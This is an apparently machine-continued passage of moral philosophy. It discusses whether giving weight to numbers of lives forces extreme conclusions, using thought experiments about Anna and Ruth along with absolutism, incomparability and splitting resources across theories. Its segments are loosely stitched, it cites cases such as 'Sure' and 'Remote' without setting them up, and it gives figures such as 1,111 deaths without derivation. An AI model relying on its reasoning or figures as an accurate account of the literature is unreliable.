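If saving enough lives can make killing Ruth better than sparing her, then at some number of lives Anna must kill her. If no number can, then beyond some point it hardly matters how many more people Anna could save, which few people who care about scale will accept. The same argument works if we add tiny probabilities or barely good lives, so anyone who gives scale some weight, however large the numbers get, seems bound to accept the conclusions that critics hold against the total view. Averaging over moral theories doesn't avoid this, because it measures all their values in the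 same units and so allows one theory to outweigh the rest.

The argument assumes that we can compare any two options and that all values fit on the ordinary number line. An absolutist about killing rejects the second assumption. She counts lives when neither option requires murder, but holds that no number of lives saved can outweigh a murder. Her view protects Ruth, but it doesn't help with the gamble on two planets threatened by asteroids, because no plausible constraint forbids either plan. We could also reject the first assumption and say that, as the lives added to B increase, neither option is better and we have to use our judgement. Adding up welfare would then still be a useful guide to choosing between charities, but it wouldn't be a complete theory, and Anna would have no rule for hard cases.

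Even where the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that all moral views lead to equally extreme conclusions. A threshold deontologist who would kill to save a million people has accepted one extreme conclusion, but she still spares Ruth in Sure and the young man in Transplant.

Splitting resources doesn't refute the argument either. When the prize in Remote rises from 10,000 expected lives to $10^{20}$, the total view's share of Anna's money stays at a tenth, so the size of the prize doesn't affect how she divides her money. It still matters within that tenth, which the subagent will give to whatever long shot has the highest expected total. The split therefore limits the damage to a tenth of her giving, which may be enough for donations.

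It doesn't protect Ruth, because a tenth of Anna's time is enough to commit a murder. Chappell protects Ruth with a separate rule that speculative reasoning must not lead us to atrocities, which he bases on his case against naive instrumentalism. Both safeguards are for people who make mistakes. Chappell allows that maximising expected choiceworthiness may be a good approach for ideal agents. An ideal Anna with 10 per cent confidence in the total view would kill Ruth in Sure unless the rival theory counted the killing as worse than 1,111 deaths.
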